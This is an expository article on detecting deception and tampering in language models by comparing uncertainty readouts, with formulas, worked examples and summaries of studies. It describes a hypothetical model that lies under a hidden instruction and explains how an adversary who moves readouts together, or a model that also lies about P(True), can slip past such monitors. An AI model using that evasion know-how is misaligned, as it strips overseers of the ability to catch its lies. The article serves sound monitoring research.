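# Comparing a language model's uncertainty signals to detect tampering and deception

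## Four ways to read a language model's uncertainty

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Four kinds of signal indicate how sure it is of an answer: the probabilities it assigned to the words, the confidence it states when asked, how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, and patterns in its internal activity. A readout is a procedure that turns any of these signals into a number for how sure the model is. Engineers mostly use readouts to catch mistakes, by sending low-scoring answers to a person to check. Comparing several readouts of the same answer might also reveal that a model is lying or that someone has tampered with it.

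The example used throughout is a user asking what year the Tarnwick Bridge opened. The bridge and all numbers about it are fictional, and the correct answer is defined as 1931. A model makes an error if it answers 1913 and represents that answer as true. It lies if it represents the year as 1931 but answers 1913 anyway. Tampering is an outside change to the model's input, context, activations or weights that alters its answers or readouts. For example, someone might slip a forged history of the bridge into the documents the model consults. The model may well then answer 1913 without lying.

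The difference between an error and a lie depends on what the model believes, so researchers need a test for belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to make the receiver accept it, and an inaccuracy as a false belief. To identify the belief, they ask the model about the same fact three times with no pressure to mislead, and they record "no belief" when the replies conflict. *Telling FIBS* (2026) leaves out intent and tests only for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. Neither definition counts a confabulation as a lie, because a confabulation is a confident false answer where the model has no firm belief.

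### How a model arrives at a probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which encodes information about the text so far. The model uses the last hidden state to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software uses the model's probabilities unchanged at a temperature of one, and almost always picks the most likely token when the temperature is near zero.

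### Token probability and P(True)

The most direct readout is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. Multiplying those probabilities together penalises long answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply out to 0.35, though no single token in the answer was in much doubt. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the average of the log-probabilities and converts it back:

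token probability = exp[ (1/N) × Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x) ]

Here x is everything that precedes the answer, including the question, sᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and N is the number of tokens in the answer. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) remark in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that length normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

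Suppose the model answers the bridge question with just "1931", in two tokens. It gave "19" a probability of 0.5, because half the time it would have begun with "It opened in", and it then gave "31" a probability of 0.6. The product is 0.30 and the geometric mean is 0.55. Some of the missing probability reflects doubt about the year and some reflects only the choice between two phrasings, but the formula cannot separate them. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, call this a major limitation, because the number measures confidence in how the model words a claim, and the claim itself may deserve more or less confidence. The problem is smaller when the answer must be one of a few fixed options. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, apply the softmax to the option tokens alone and take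 the probability of the chosen one.

Token probability requires no computation beyond generating the answer, but the monitor needs the model's output probabilities, which a provider may withhold. The probability also depends heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four question sets. The mean score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A threshold set under one prompt is therefore probably useless under another.

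P(True) also uses a token's probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The monitor shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and records the probability of "(A)". For "1931", that probability might be 0.65. The phrasing of the year matters much less here because it is part of the input, and the probability measures the model's judgement of the answer.

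That judgement needs a second, short call to the model and, again, token probabilities. Where a provider withholds them, the monitor can ask for the verdict many times and count how often each one comes back, as *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) does. The judgement also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) presented identical answers to six open-weight models, sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as a suggestion from the user. P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn.

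### Verbalized confidence

The simplest way to read a model's uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. A common prompt, which goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration*, tells the model to give only its best guess, followed by a number between 0.0 and 1.0 for how likely that guess is to be right. For example, the model might answer 1931 with a probability of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues instead ask for a score from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues try both a percentage and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", whose steps they convert to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.

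This readout needs only text, so it works on any model that a user can talk to, and it uses only a few extra tokens in the same reply. Like P(True), it measures the model's judgement about an answer, but the model has to write that judgement as a number, so its habits in writing numbers affect the result. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, which found that stated confidence falls mostly between 80 and 100 percent and mostly on multiples of five. This leaves few distinct values for telling answers apart.

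A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions, kept the answers fixed, and asked for confidence again in equivalent words. The rewording alone moved scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and pushed between 4 and 9 percent of answers across a threshold of 0.8. The stated number also doesn't have to match the model's internal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between the two on individual questions.

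### Sampling consistency and semantic entropy

A monitor can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. In the crudest version, which Meyer and colleagues use, the score is the fraction of three further answers that match the first. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which uses a more careful definition of a match and has three steps.

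First the monitor samples answers to one question, changing only the random seed. Ten samples at temperature one is a usual setting, in Farquhar and colleagues' work and in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) alike. Next it sorts the answers into groups of equal meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" fall into one group, and a second language model decides each case. Finally the monitor adds up the probability in each group and takes the entropy of the result:

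semantic entropy = − Σ p(c | x) × log p(c | x)

where c runs over the groups of meaning. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for p(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version and report that it performs about as well.

Suppose six of the ten answers about the bridge mean 1931, three mean 1934 and one means 1928. The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same year and 2.30 if each meant a different year. Unlike with the other readouts, a higher value means lower confidence.

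This method measures the spread of a model's answers. The discrete version needs only text, but it takes the most computation of the four because it requires ten extra answers and comparisons between them. Grouping the answers also requires judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model answered "1 October 1998" on some runs and "1998" on others. The method put these answers into separate groups and so overstated the model's uncertainty.

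### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and estimates whether some property holds. The standard form is logistic regression. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write it as

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The label y is whatever the builder of the probe wants to detect. If y = 1 stands for "this answer is true" and the weighted sum for the bridge answer comes to 0.5, the probe outputs 0.62.

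A probe's weights are learned from labelled examples, and the labels determine what it measures. For a truth probe, Mahaut and colleagues used about 27,000 true statements drawn from Wikipedia facts and as many false ones, which they made by swapping in a wrong object ("Victor Hugo was born in China"). A deception probe needs truthful and deceptive responses, which are harder to get because someone must first establish what the model believed. Moustafa and colleagues took theirs from an existing lie-detection benchmark and a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, without repeated sampling.

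Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation when the model runs. It needs the model's activations, so in practice only the developer can use one unless the weights are public. *AgentDecept* (2026) works around this limit for agents that ran on Google's Gemini by replaying their transcripts through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and probing that model's activations. This probe measures what GLM represents as it reads the transcript, so it cannot detect knowledge that Gemini had but never wrote down. Even when a probe is applied to the model under study, a high score shows only that a feature correlated with the label can be decoded from the hidden state. Further tests are needed to tell whether that feature is truth or something that accompanied truth in the training examples.

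### The same question with a liar

The model could also represent the year as 1931 but answer 1913 every time because a hidden instruction tells it to. The table compares this consistently deceptive model with the unsure model from the previous paragraphs and an honest model that is sure of its answer. All values are invented.

| Readout | Honest, unsure: "1931" | Honest, sure: "1931" | Consistent liar: "1913" |
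|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth probe | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Ten repetitions of the same lie fall into one group of meaning, so the entropy is zero, as it is for the honest model that knows the date. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address this kind of systematic misleading. An honest model can also have zero entropy when it is wrong. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that reliably replies "I don't know" has low entropy too.

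The liar's column shows the values one would hope to get from P(True) and the truth probe, but real models may not produce them. A model that lies about the year can also lie about whether the year is right. P(True) would then rise to 0.95, and only the probe would disagree with the other readouts.

### Measuring how good a readout is

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a hundred answers at 0.8 confidence and eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is expected calibration error. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If 70 percent of fifty answers at 0.9 are right, and 60 percent of fifty answers at 0.6 are right, the error is half of 0.2 plus half of 0, or 0.10. Chat models tend to be poorly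 calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning and the chat format together raised the calibration error of answer probabilities by 15.8 percentage points on average, compared with the same models before tuning.

A lie detector needs to rank lies above honest answers, and it can do this without being calibrated. AUROC measures this ranking as the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every score would ruin any calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

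An AUROC means little unless we know which two groups the detector had to separate. For right against wrong answers, Meyer and colleagues report 0.956 and 0.937 for verbalized confidence in their two models, and 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. These figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors. On questions that invite common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. These results don't show how well any of the signals detects lies.

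The value can fall below 0.5 when a detector compares honest answers with lies, which means that the detector ranks them backwards. One of Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probes scored 0.84 on a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, but 0.13 on cases where the model denied having hazardous knowledge that it had. They also trained and tested a separate probe within the second set, using activations from a follow-up question, and it scored 0.95. The hidden states therefore carried a usable signal in those cases, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for it.

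AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor in use has to use one. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags at that threshold, so 20 flags on 1,000 honest answers is a rate of 2 percent. If there is one lie in addition to those 1,000 answers, a person has to pick it out from 20 false alarms, if the detector flagged it at all. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when the false positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for falsified reports has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches 56.8 percent of the falsifying runs at a threshold that flags 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when the permitted rate is 1 percent.

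## The argument for comparing readouts, and what it needs

In the bridge example, the truth probe gave the liar's answer a low value, but such a value is ambiguous by itself, because an honest model that doubts its answer may have one too. Its combination with a high token probability is more telling. An honest model with such a low probe value would normally spread its probability over several years, whereas the liar's answer had a token probability of 0.96. The argument for comparing readouts is that such combinations are rare unless the model is lying or someone has tampered with it. It has four premises:

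1. The readouts are distinct measurements, so one can change while another stays the same.
2. In honest use they keep a predictable relation to each other.
3. Lying or tampering moves some readouts and not others.
4. An adversary who knows of the check cannot easily preserve the relation.

If all four hold, a broken relation is evidence of manipulation, meaning either a lie or tampering. Similarly, a car's speedometer measures speed by counting turns of the wheels, and a satellite receiver measures it by tracking the car's position. Both readings fall when the car slows down, but only the speedometer's reading changes if someone alters the speedometer.

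Readouts can't easily be both distinct and predictably related. Comparing two readouts reveals nothing if software computes one directly from the other, because they always agree, or if they are unrelated, because every combination is normal. The argument needs readouts that respond to the same thing in honest use but through different mechanisms. The premise about adversaries matters only where someone knows of the check, so a comparison that a determined adversary could defeat might still catch a model that lies without regard to monitoring.

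The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often manipulated answers break the relation than honest ones do. If 98 percent of manipulated answers and 1 percent of honest ones break it, then a broken relation multiplies the odds of manipulation by 98. But if manipulation is rare enough, most answers that break the relation will still be honest.

### The case in its favour

The definition of a lie partly supports the premise that lying changes only some readouts. A lying model represents its statement as false and an honest model making the same statement does not, so the two models must differ internally even if their words are identical. The definition does not guarantee that any available readout will detect this difference.

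*Rift* (2026) offers the clearest demonstration that comparing readouts can help distinguish lying from error. It compares versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One version gives wrong answers despite knowing the right ones. Another, the "naive liar", gives the same wrong answers without that knowledge, so it does not lie in the sense used here. The experiment applies the model's output step to each of its upper layers and counts how many different tokens rank first across those layers. In the smallest GPT-2, this count separated the knowing version from the naive one with an AUROC of 0.97, and from an honest version with an AUROC of 0.92. Wrongness cannot explain the first result, since both versions gave the same wrong answers. The experiment does not show whether the effect carries over to much larger models.

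Comparing readouts could also remove a common source of false alarms. Hard questions tend to lower every readout, so flagging low values of any one readout catches hard questions along with lies. Subtracting one readout from another removes the part they share.

The most practical advantage is that the monitor needs no examples of lies, only an honest baseline, which is the joint distribution of the readouts when the model is neither lying nor tampered with. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the closest existing test of this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the "Bob" model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They placed a truth probe on every layer, recorded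 the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new case lay from that baseline. The best detectors, built without any of Bob's questions, separated his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The scores were lowest, between 0.73 and 0.90 for the supervised probes, on three tasks where the models behaved much the same under either name.

This result only partly supports the argument. All the readouts were probes on layers of one model, so the experiment did not compare different kinds of readout. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, also pointed out that every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing its absence. They replaced the two names with 32, gave the detectors only a few of the Alice-like ones, and tested on names the detectors had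 not seen. A similar distance, computed on raw activations, then averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was often near perfect for arithmetic, but for Llama the detectors averaged 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on the sentiment of reviews, even though the model had learned to make the errors in both tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

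### Three disagreement scores

A disagreement score measures how far a set of readouts departs from the honest baseline. The readouts have different scales, so the monitor standardises each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from honest use. It also reverses the sign of semantic entropy, so that a higher value always means more confidence. Below, z₁ and z₂ are two standardised readouts and r is their correlation in honest use.

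The simplest score is their difference, divided by its own standard deviation:

difference score = (z₁ − z₂) / √(2(1 − r))

Each standardised readout has a variance of 1, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2r. The formula comes from neuropsychology, where researchers ask whether a brain-damaged patient's scores on two abilities differ by an abnormal amount. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, trace its use as a test to Payne and Jones in 1957. A score of zero means that both readouts are equally far above or below their own averages, though the original numbers may still differ. Similarly, McEnturff, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing raw score difference, multilevel modeling, and structural equation modeling methods*, note that married partners' standardised satisfaction scores can match even if the partners are not equally satisfied.

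The second score predicts one readout from the other and measures what is left over, which statisticians call the residual:

residual score = (z₁ − r·z₂) / √(1 − r²)

The factor r accounts for regression to the mean. If r is 0.5 and one readout is two standard deviations below its mean, the best prediction for the other is only one standard deviation below its mean. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* (Murray, Vollmer and colleagues, 2021) describes the same choice between simple and predicted differences when doctors compare a patient's test scores over time. The prediction can also use variables such as the patient's age and education. A monitor could likewise use the topic of the question or the length of the answer.

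For more than two readouts, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a whole profile lies from the honest average:

M = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here x is the list of readouts for one answer, μ is the list of their means over honest answers, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances over honest answers. Mallen and colleagues used this score. For two standardised readouts z₁ and z₂ with correlation r, M² is (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²). If the readouts are jointly normal, M² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are readouts (Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford, 2016, *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index*). Under that assumption, 1 percent of honest answers have an M above 3.03 when there are two readouts. M also grows when all readouts move together, so a high value need not mean that they disagree.

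In the bridge example, suppose token probability averages 0.80 in honest use with a standard deviation of 0.10, the truth probe averages 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and r is 0.5. The liar's token probability of 0.96 is 1.6 standard deviations above its mean, and its probe value of 0.12 is 3.2 below. The difference score is 4.8, the residual score for token probability is 3.7, and M is 4.9, all far in the tail. The honest but unsure model has a token probability of 0.55 and a probe value of 0.62. Its difference score is −1.8 and its M is 2.6, so neither score flags it at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

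### How much a comparison can gain

The benefit of a comparison depends heavily on r. Suppose two readouts are jointly normal in honest use, and manipulation raises one of them by two standard deviations. A monitor that tests only for a rise, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, has a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean. If it uses only the readout that moves, it detects the 37 percent of manipulated cases that lie more than 0.33 standard deviations above the new mean.

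The difference between the readouts still shifts by 2, but its spread is √(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.135, the average correlation Zhang and colleagues reported between stated and token-based confidence, the spread is 1.32. The shift is then only 1.52 standard deviations, and the monitor catches 21 percent, fewer than it would catch using the first readout alone. At r = 0.9, the spread is 0.45, the shift is 4.47 standard deviations, and the monitor catches 98 percent. The difference works better than the single readout only when its spread is below 1, which requires r to exceed 0.5.

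The residual avoids the loss at low correlations because it gives an uninformative second readout little weight. Its spread is √(1 − r²), so the monitor catches 38 percent at r = 0.135 and 99 percent at r = 0.9. No other test with the same false positive rate can detect this shift more often, so a second readout at r = 0.135 adds at most about one percentage point.

The table shows the share of manipulated answers that each score catches, including the case where manipulation raises both readouts by two standard deviations. The last row is for the plain average of the two readouts.

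| Score | One moves, r = 0.135 | One moves, r = 0.9 | Both move, r = 0.135 | Both move, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single readout | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Difference | 21% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Residual | 38% | 99% | 28% | 3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21% | 95% | 42% | 22% |
| Average | 16% | 10% | 63% | 39% |

When both readouts move equally, the shift cancels out of the difference, and the monitor flags only the 1 percent of cases it would have flagged anyway. The residual at r = 0.9 catches only 3 percent. An adversary who can move the readouts together can therefore defeat the comparison without keeping either one normal. This is also a problem without an adversary. When two readouts correlate strongly, it is usually because they depend on the same internal process, and manipulation that acts on that process will probably move both. The high correlation that makes comparison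 powerful may therefore also indicate that the readouts will not diverge under manipulation.

To use the residual, the monitor must also choose correctly which readout to predict. If manipulation raises the predictor instead of the predicted readout, and the monitor looks for an unusually low residual, it catches 96 percent of manipulated cases at r = 0.9 but only 2 percent at r = 0.135.

Random noise in the readouts limits how high r can go. If independent noise makes up 20 percent of each readout's variance, r cannot exceed 0.8, and at that value the difference catches 80 percent. Semantic entropy from ten samples is only an estimate, so some of this noise is unavoidable. McEnturff and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that difference scores become less reliable as the two measures correlate more. That criticism matters less for detection, because the monitor is meant to remove what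 the two readouts share.

Collecting more honest answers does not solve the problem either. Rittmo and McIntosh explain that a larger control group gives a better estimate of the normal distribution but does not make it narrower. In their example, a patient scores two standard deviations below the average of 16 controls, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level has a 58 percent chance of detecting the deficit. Unlimited controls would raise that only to 64 percent. Measuring the suspect model repeatedly helps more. If manipulation affects four answers and the noise in them is independent, their average has half the spread of a single answer, and even the single readout detects 95 percent of cases at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

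### Comparing and pooling

A monitor can also pool its readouts, averaging them as measures of the same thing so that their errors partly cancel. The table shows that pooling behaves differently from comparing. When both readouts respond to manipulation, the average catches 63 percent at r = 0.135 but 39 percent at r = 0.9, because errors that the readouts share do not cancel. When only one responds, averaging dilutes its signal and does worse than using that readout alone.

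The most powerful test for a shift in one readout subtracts a multiple of the other (z₁ − r·z₂), while the most powerful test for an equal shift in both adds them (z₁ + z₂). Comparison needs readouts that move together in honest use and diverge under manipulation, whereas pooling needs readouts that both respond to manipulation and have uncorrelated errors. Evidence that two monitors make independent mistakes is therefore a reason to pool them, but not a reason to expect that a gap between them will reveal a lie.

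Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested pooling on ordinary question answering in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They took a weighted average of the probability a model gave to an answer and the probability from a probe on its last layer. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and question set. The largest gain came on science questions with GPT-J, where accuracy was 84.1 percent for the model's own probabilities, 88.6 percent for the probe and 90.5 percent for the average. Averaging helped because each source was often confident and correct where the other was unsure. Mallen and colleagues make the general point that a new source of information can be useful without being more accurate than existing ones, as long as its errors are different.

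Adding monitors does not help if they all miss the same cases, and even different kinds of monitor can do so. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail in the same places, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the main detector and two alternatives. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected its answer were more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types brought no improvement.

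When it is unclear whether manipulation will move one readout or both, a monitor can compare the two readouts and also apply a threshold to each. Every extra test adds false alarms, so keeping the overall false alarm rate at 1 percent requires a stricter threshold for each test.

### What the calculation assumes

The percentages assume that the readouts are normally distributed, and real readouts often are not. Most lie between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues found that chat-tuned models often have token probabilities bunched near 1. If verbalized confidence averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.04, it cannot rise by two standard deviations. Murray and colleagues describe the same ceiling in a dementia test, which is less reliable for patients who answer its easier parts perfectly. *Verbal Comprehension Ability in Aphasia* warns that the Payne and Jones formula may overstate how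 abnormal a difference is when the scores are not normally distributed. A monitor with thresholds based on that formula would then raise extra false alarms.

A monitor can avoid this error by setting its threshold at the measured value that only 1 percent of honest answers exceed. With 1,000 honest answers, however, only ten lie beyond that value, so the estimate is rough. The Mahalanobis distance is harder to fix. Elfadaly and colleagues cite an argument from causal inference that it performs poorly with more than eight variables or when the data aren't normally distributed, and a monitor with one probe per layer easily exceeds eight. Their simulations also show that the usual estimates of how rare a profile is can be badly biased when the baseline sample is small.

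Small samples also make tests of differences less reliable. Rittmo and McIntosh report simulations of a corrected difference test on patients whose two abilities were equally impaired. The test should have found no difference, but its false-positive rate rose as the impairment became more extreme, reaching 35 percent for scores eight standard deviations from the mean. A monitor with few honest examples might similarly flag an honest answer because both readouts are unusually low.

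The baseline must also stay the same between calibration and use. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between the doubt in a model's wording and its semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on a set of search queries and 0.05 on questions about less popular subjects. Suppose a monitor's threshold on the difference between these two signals gives a 1 percent false positive rate when the correlation is 0.59. On questions where the correlation is 0.05, the rate rises to about 6 percent, even if the signals' means and standard deviations do not change.

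A change in the means can cause more false alarms, especially when the readouts are strongly correlated. If one readout drifts upward by half a standard deviation for innocent reasons, a threshold on that readout flags 3 percent of honest answers. A threshold on the difference between the readouts flags 11 percent at r = 0.9, because the difference has a narrow spread, which makes drift stand out as much as manipulation. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold fitted to easy truthful answers may be hard to apply to difficult truthful ones, but their AUROC results do not test this.

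Finally, the one-sided test depends on correctly predicting which way manipulation will move the readout. If the prediction is wrong, the test catches almost nothing. Testing in both directions at the same total false positive rate raises the threshold to 2.58 and lowers the single readout's detection rate from 37 to 28 percent. The detection rate for the difference between readouts falls from 98 to 97 percent at r = 0.9, but from 21 to 15 percent at r = 0.135. The Mahalanobis distance ignores direction. *Hippocampal abnormality and response to vagus nerve stimulation in epilepsy* notes that on brain scans a high distance can reflect either shrinkage or enlargement. For a monitor, it could reflect unusually low confidence as well as unusually high confidence.

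The right direction for a one-sided test may differ between models. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that instructions to state falsehoods sometimes change a model's token probabilities, but in a direction that depends on the model. Gaining the extra power of a one-sided test would therefore require examples of lies from the monitored model, and the monitor would lose the advantage of learning from honest answers alone.

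## How closely the readouts agree in ordinary use

Researchers can test the first two premises on unmanipulated models by asking ordinary questions, taking two readouts of each answer and correlating them. They have done this mostly with token probability and verbalized confidence. These are clearly distinct measurements, but they correlate only weakly, and the correlation varies with the model, the task and the prompt.

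### Token probability and verbalized confidence

Zhang and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They gave 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families eight classification tasks and correlated the two readouts across questions, separately for each combination of model, task and prompt. The average correlation was 0.135. At that level, one readout accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance in the other.

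The same study also reports a much higher correlation, 0.48, but this one is between averages. Each combination of model, task and prompt contributed a single point, its average on each readout. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, scored higher on both readouts than base models, which have only learned to continue text, so mixing the two groups produces a correlation. The correlation is 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models alone.

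Despite that zero, the two readouts were correlated question by question within instruction-tuned models. The average correlation was 0.172, against 0.118 for base models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A monitor judges individual answers, so the relevant figures for it are these lower per-question correlations, not the 0.48.

The per-question correlation also varies widely across models, tasks and prompts. It averaged 0.34 for Qwen2.5 models, 0.22 for their successors, Qwen3, and 0.06 for Llama 3. For Qwen2.5-14B, under the same prompt, it was 0.58 on recognising paraphrased questions and 0.18 on a test of inference. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because when Zhang and colleagues redrew their samples of 200 questions from larger pools, about 94 percent of the estimates for these two tasks fell within 0.10 of the value for the whole pool. On a third task,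 changing only the prompt raised the same model's correlation from 0.44 to 0.82.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found somewhat higher and steadier correlations with larger models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 four-option factual questions. In a separate call, they showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The correlation between the chosen level and the calibrated token probability was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.37 for Gemma, 0.41 for DeepSeek and 0.43 for Qwen.

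In translation, by contrast, the readouts barely agree. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, had two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, rate parts of their own translations from English into five languages. Across five ways of asking, the average rank correlation between these ratings and token probability or token entropy ranged from −0.07 to 0.17. They point out that a translator can often choose between several correct words, so token probability partly reflects the choice of wording, as it did in the bridge example.

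### Why scores near the ceiling hide a relation

Two readouts can correlate only if both vary, and instruction-tuned models often give nearly every answer a high score. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B gave ceiling verbalized confidence on 97.7 percent of 1,000 trivia questions, though only 57.2 percent of its answers were right. If the token readout were normally distributed, its correlation with verbalized confidence could not exceed about 0.37, even if the other 2.3 percent were exactly the answers with the lowest token probability, because verbalized confidence would not distinguish among the answers at the ceiling.

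Token probabilities also bunch together. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the chosen option had an average probability of 0.57 to 0.60 in base models, depending on the prompt, and 0.88 in instruction-tuned ones. Larger instruction-tuned models showed more bunching, which may be why the correlation between their readouts did not rise with size as it did in base models. A regression on the readouts' averages and spreads, along with details of the model and task, explained about half of the variation in correlation. When verbalized confidence was more spread out, the correlation tended to be higher, but so did the numerical gap between the readouts.

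Kumaran and colleagues' results show that bunching can hide much of the relation between token probabilities and verbalized confidence. They calibrated the token probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the options by a constant before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The constant for GPT-4o was 4.1. With two options, this would turn probabilities of 0.999 and 0.98 into 0.84 and 0.72, making a small difference much larger. Before scaling, the correlation with verbalized confidence was only 0.15 to 0.23 in the four models, about half its value after scaling. Rank correlations, which ignore spacing, rose much less, from 0.17–0.47 to 0.23–0.51. Most of the gain therefore came from spreading the values out, with little change in their order.

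A monitor that can read the option scores can apply the same correction if it has a set of questions with known answers. Verbalized confidence is harder to repair because rescaling can't separate two answers that the model gave the same confidence, such as 95 percent. Retraining the model can help, but it also replaces the baseline. Cacioli trained Gemma to state confidence levels based on how often its repeated answers had been correct. The share of answers at the ceiling fell to 49.8 percent, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.554 to 0.774. However, the retrained model used almost only two values, 5 and 95 percent, its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points, and a threshold set on the original model would have been useless for it.

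Honest answers can also look suspicious when a model's stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small instruction-tuned models on hard questions with ten options. In every model, verbalized confidence had a higher calibration error than token probability, by between 0.286 and 0.582. The worst cases occurred when the model spread its probability over many options but still expressed high confidence. In those cases, the two readouts disagree sharply without any deception or tampering.

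### The same answer under a different prompt

The prompt can change which signal better predicts correctness, even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang tested fixed answers under different prompts. The AUROC of token probability for correctness averaged 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Verbalized confidence stayed at 0.702, so it was the better signal only after the bare question. The ranking reversed clearly in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed a similar shift.

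Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's turn had little effect, changing verbalized confidence's lead from 0.134 to 0.153. Adding a request for a short guess put token probability ahead by 0.019, and the full prompt, which also asked for a probability, widened that lead to 0.055. Two monitors could therefore both leave out any request for confidence and still reach different conclusions about the same answers.

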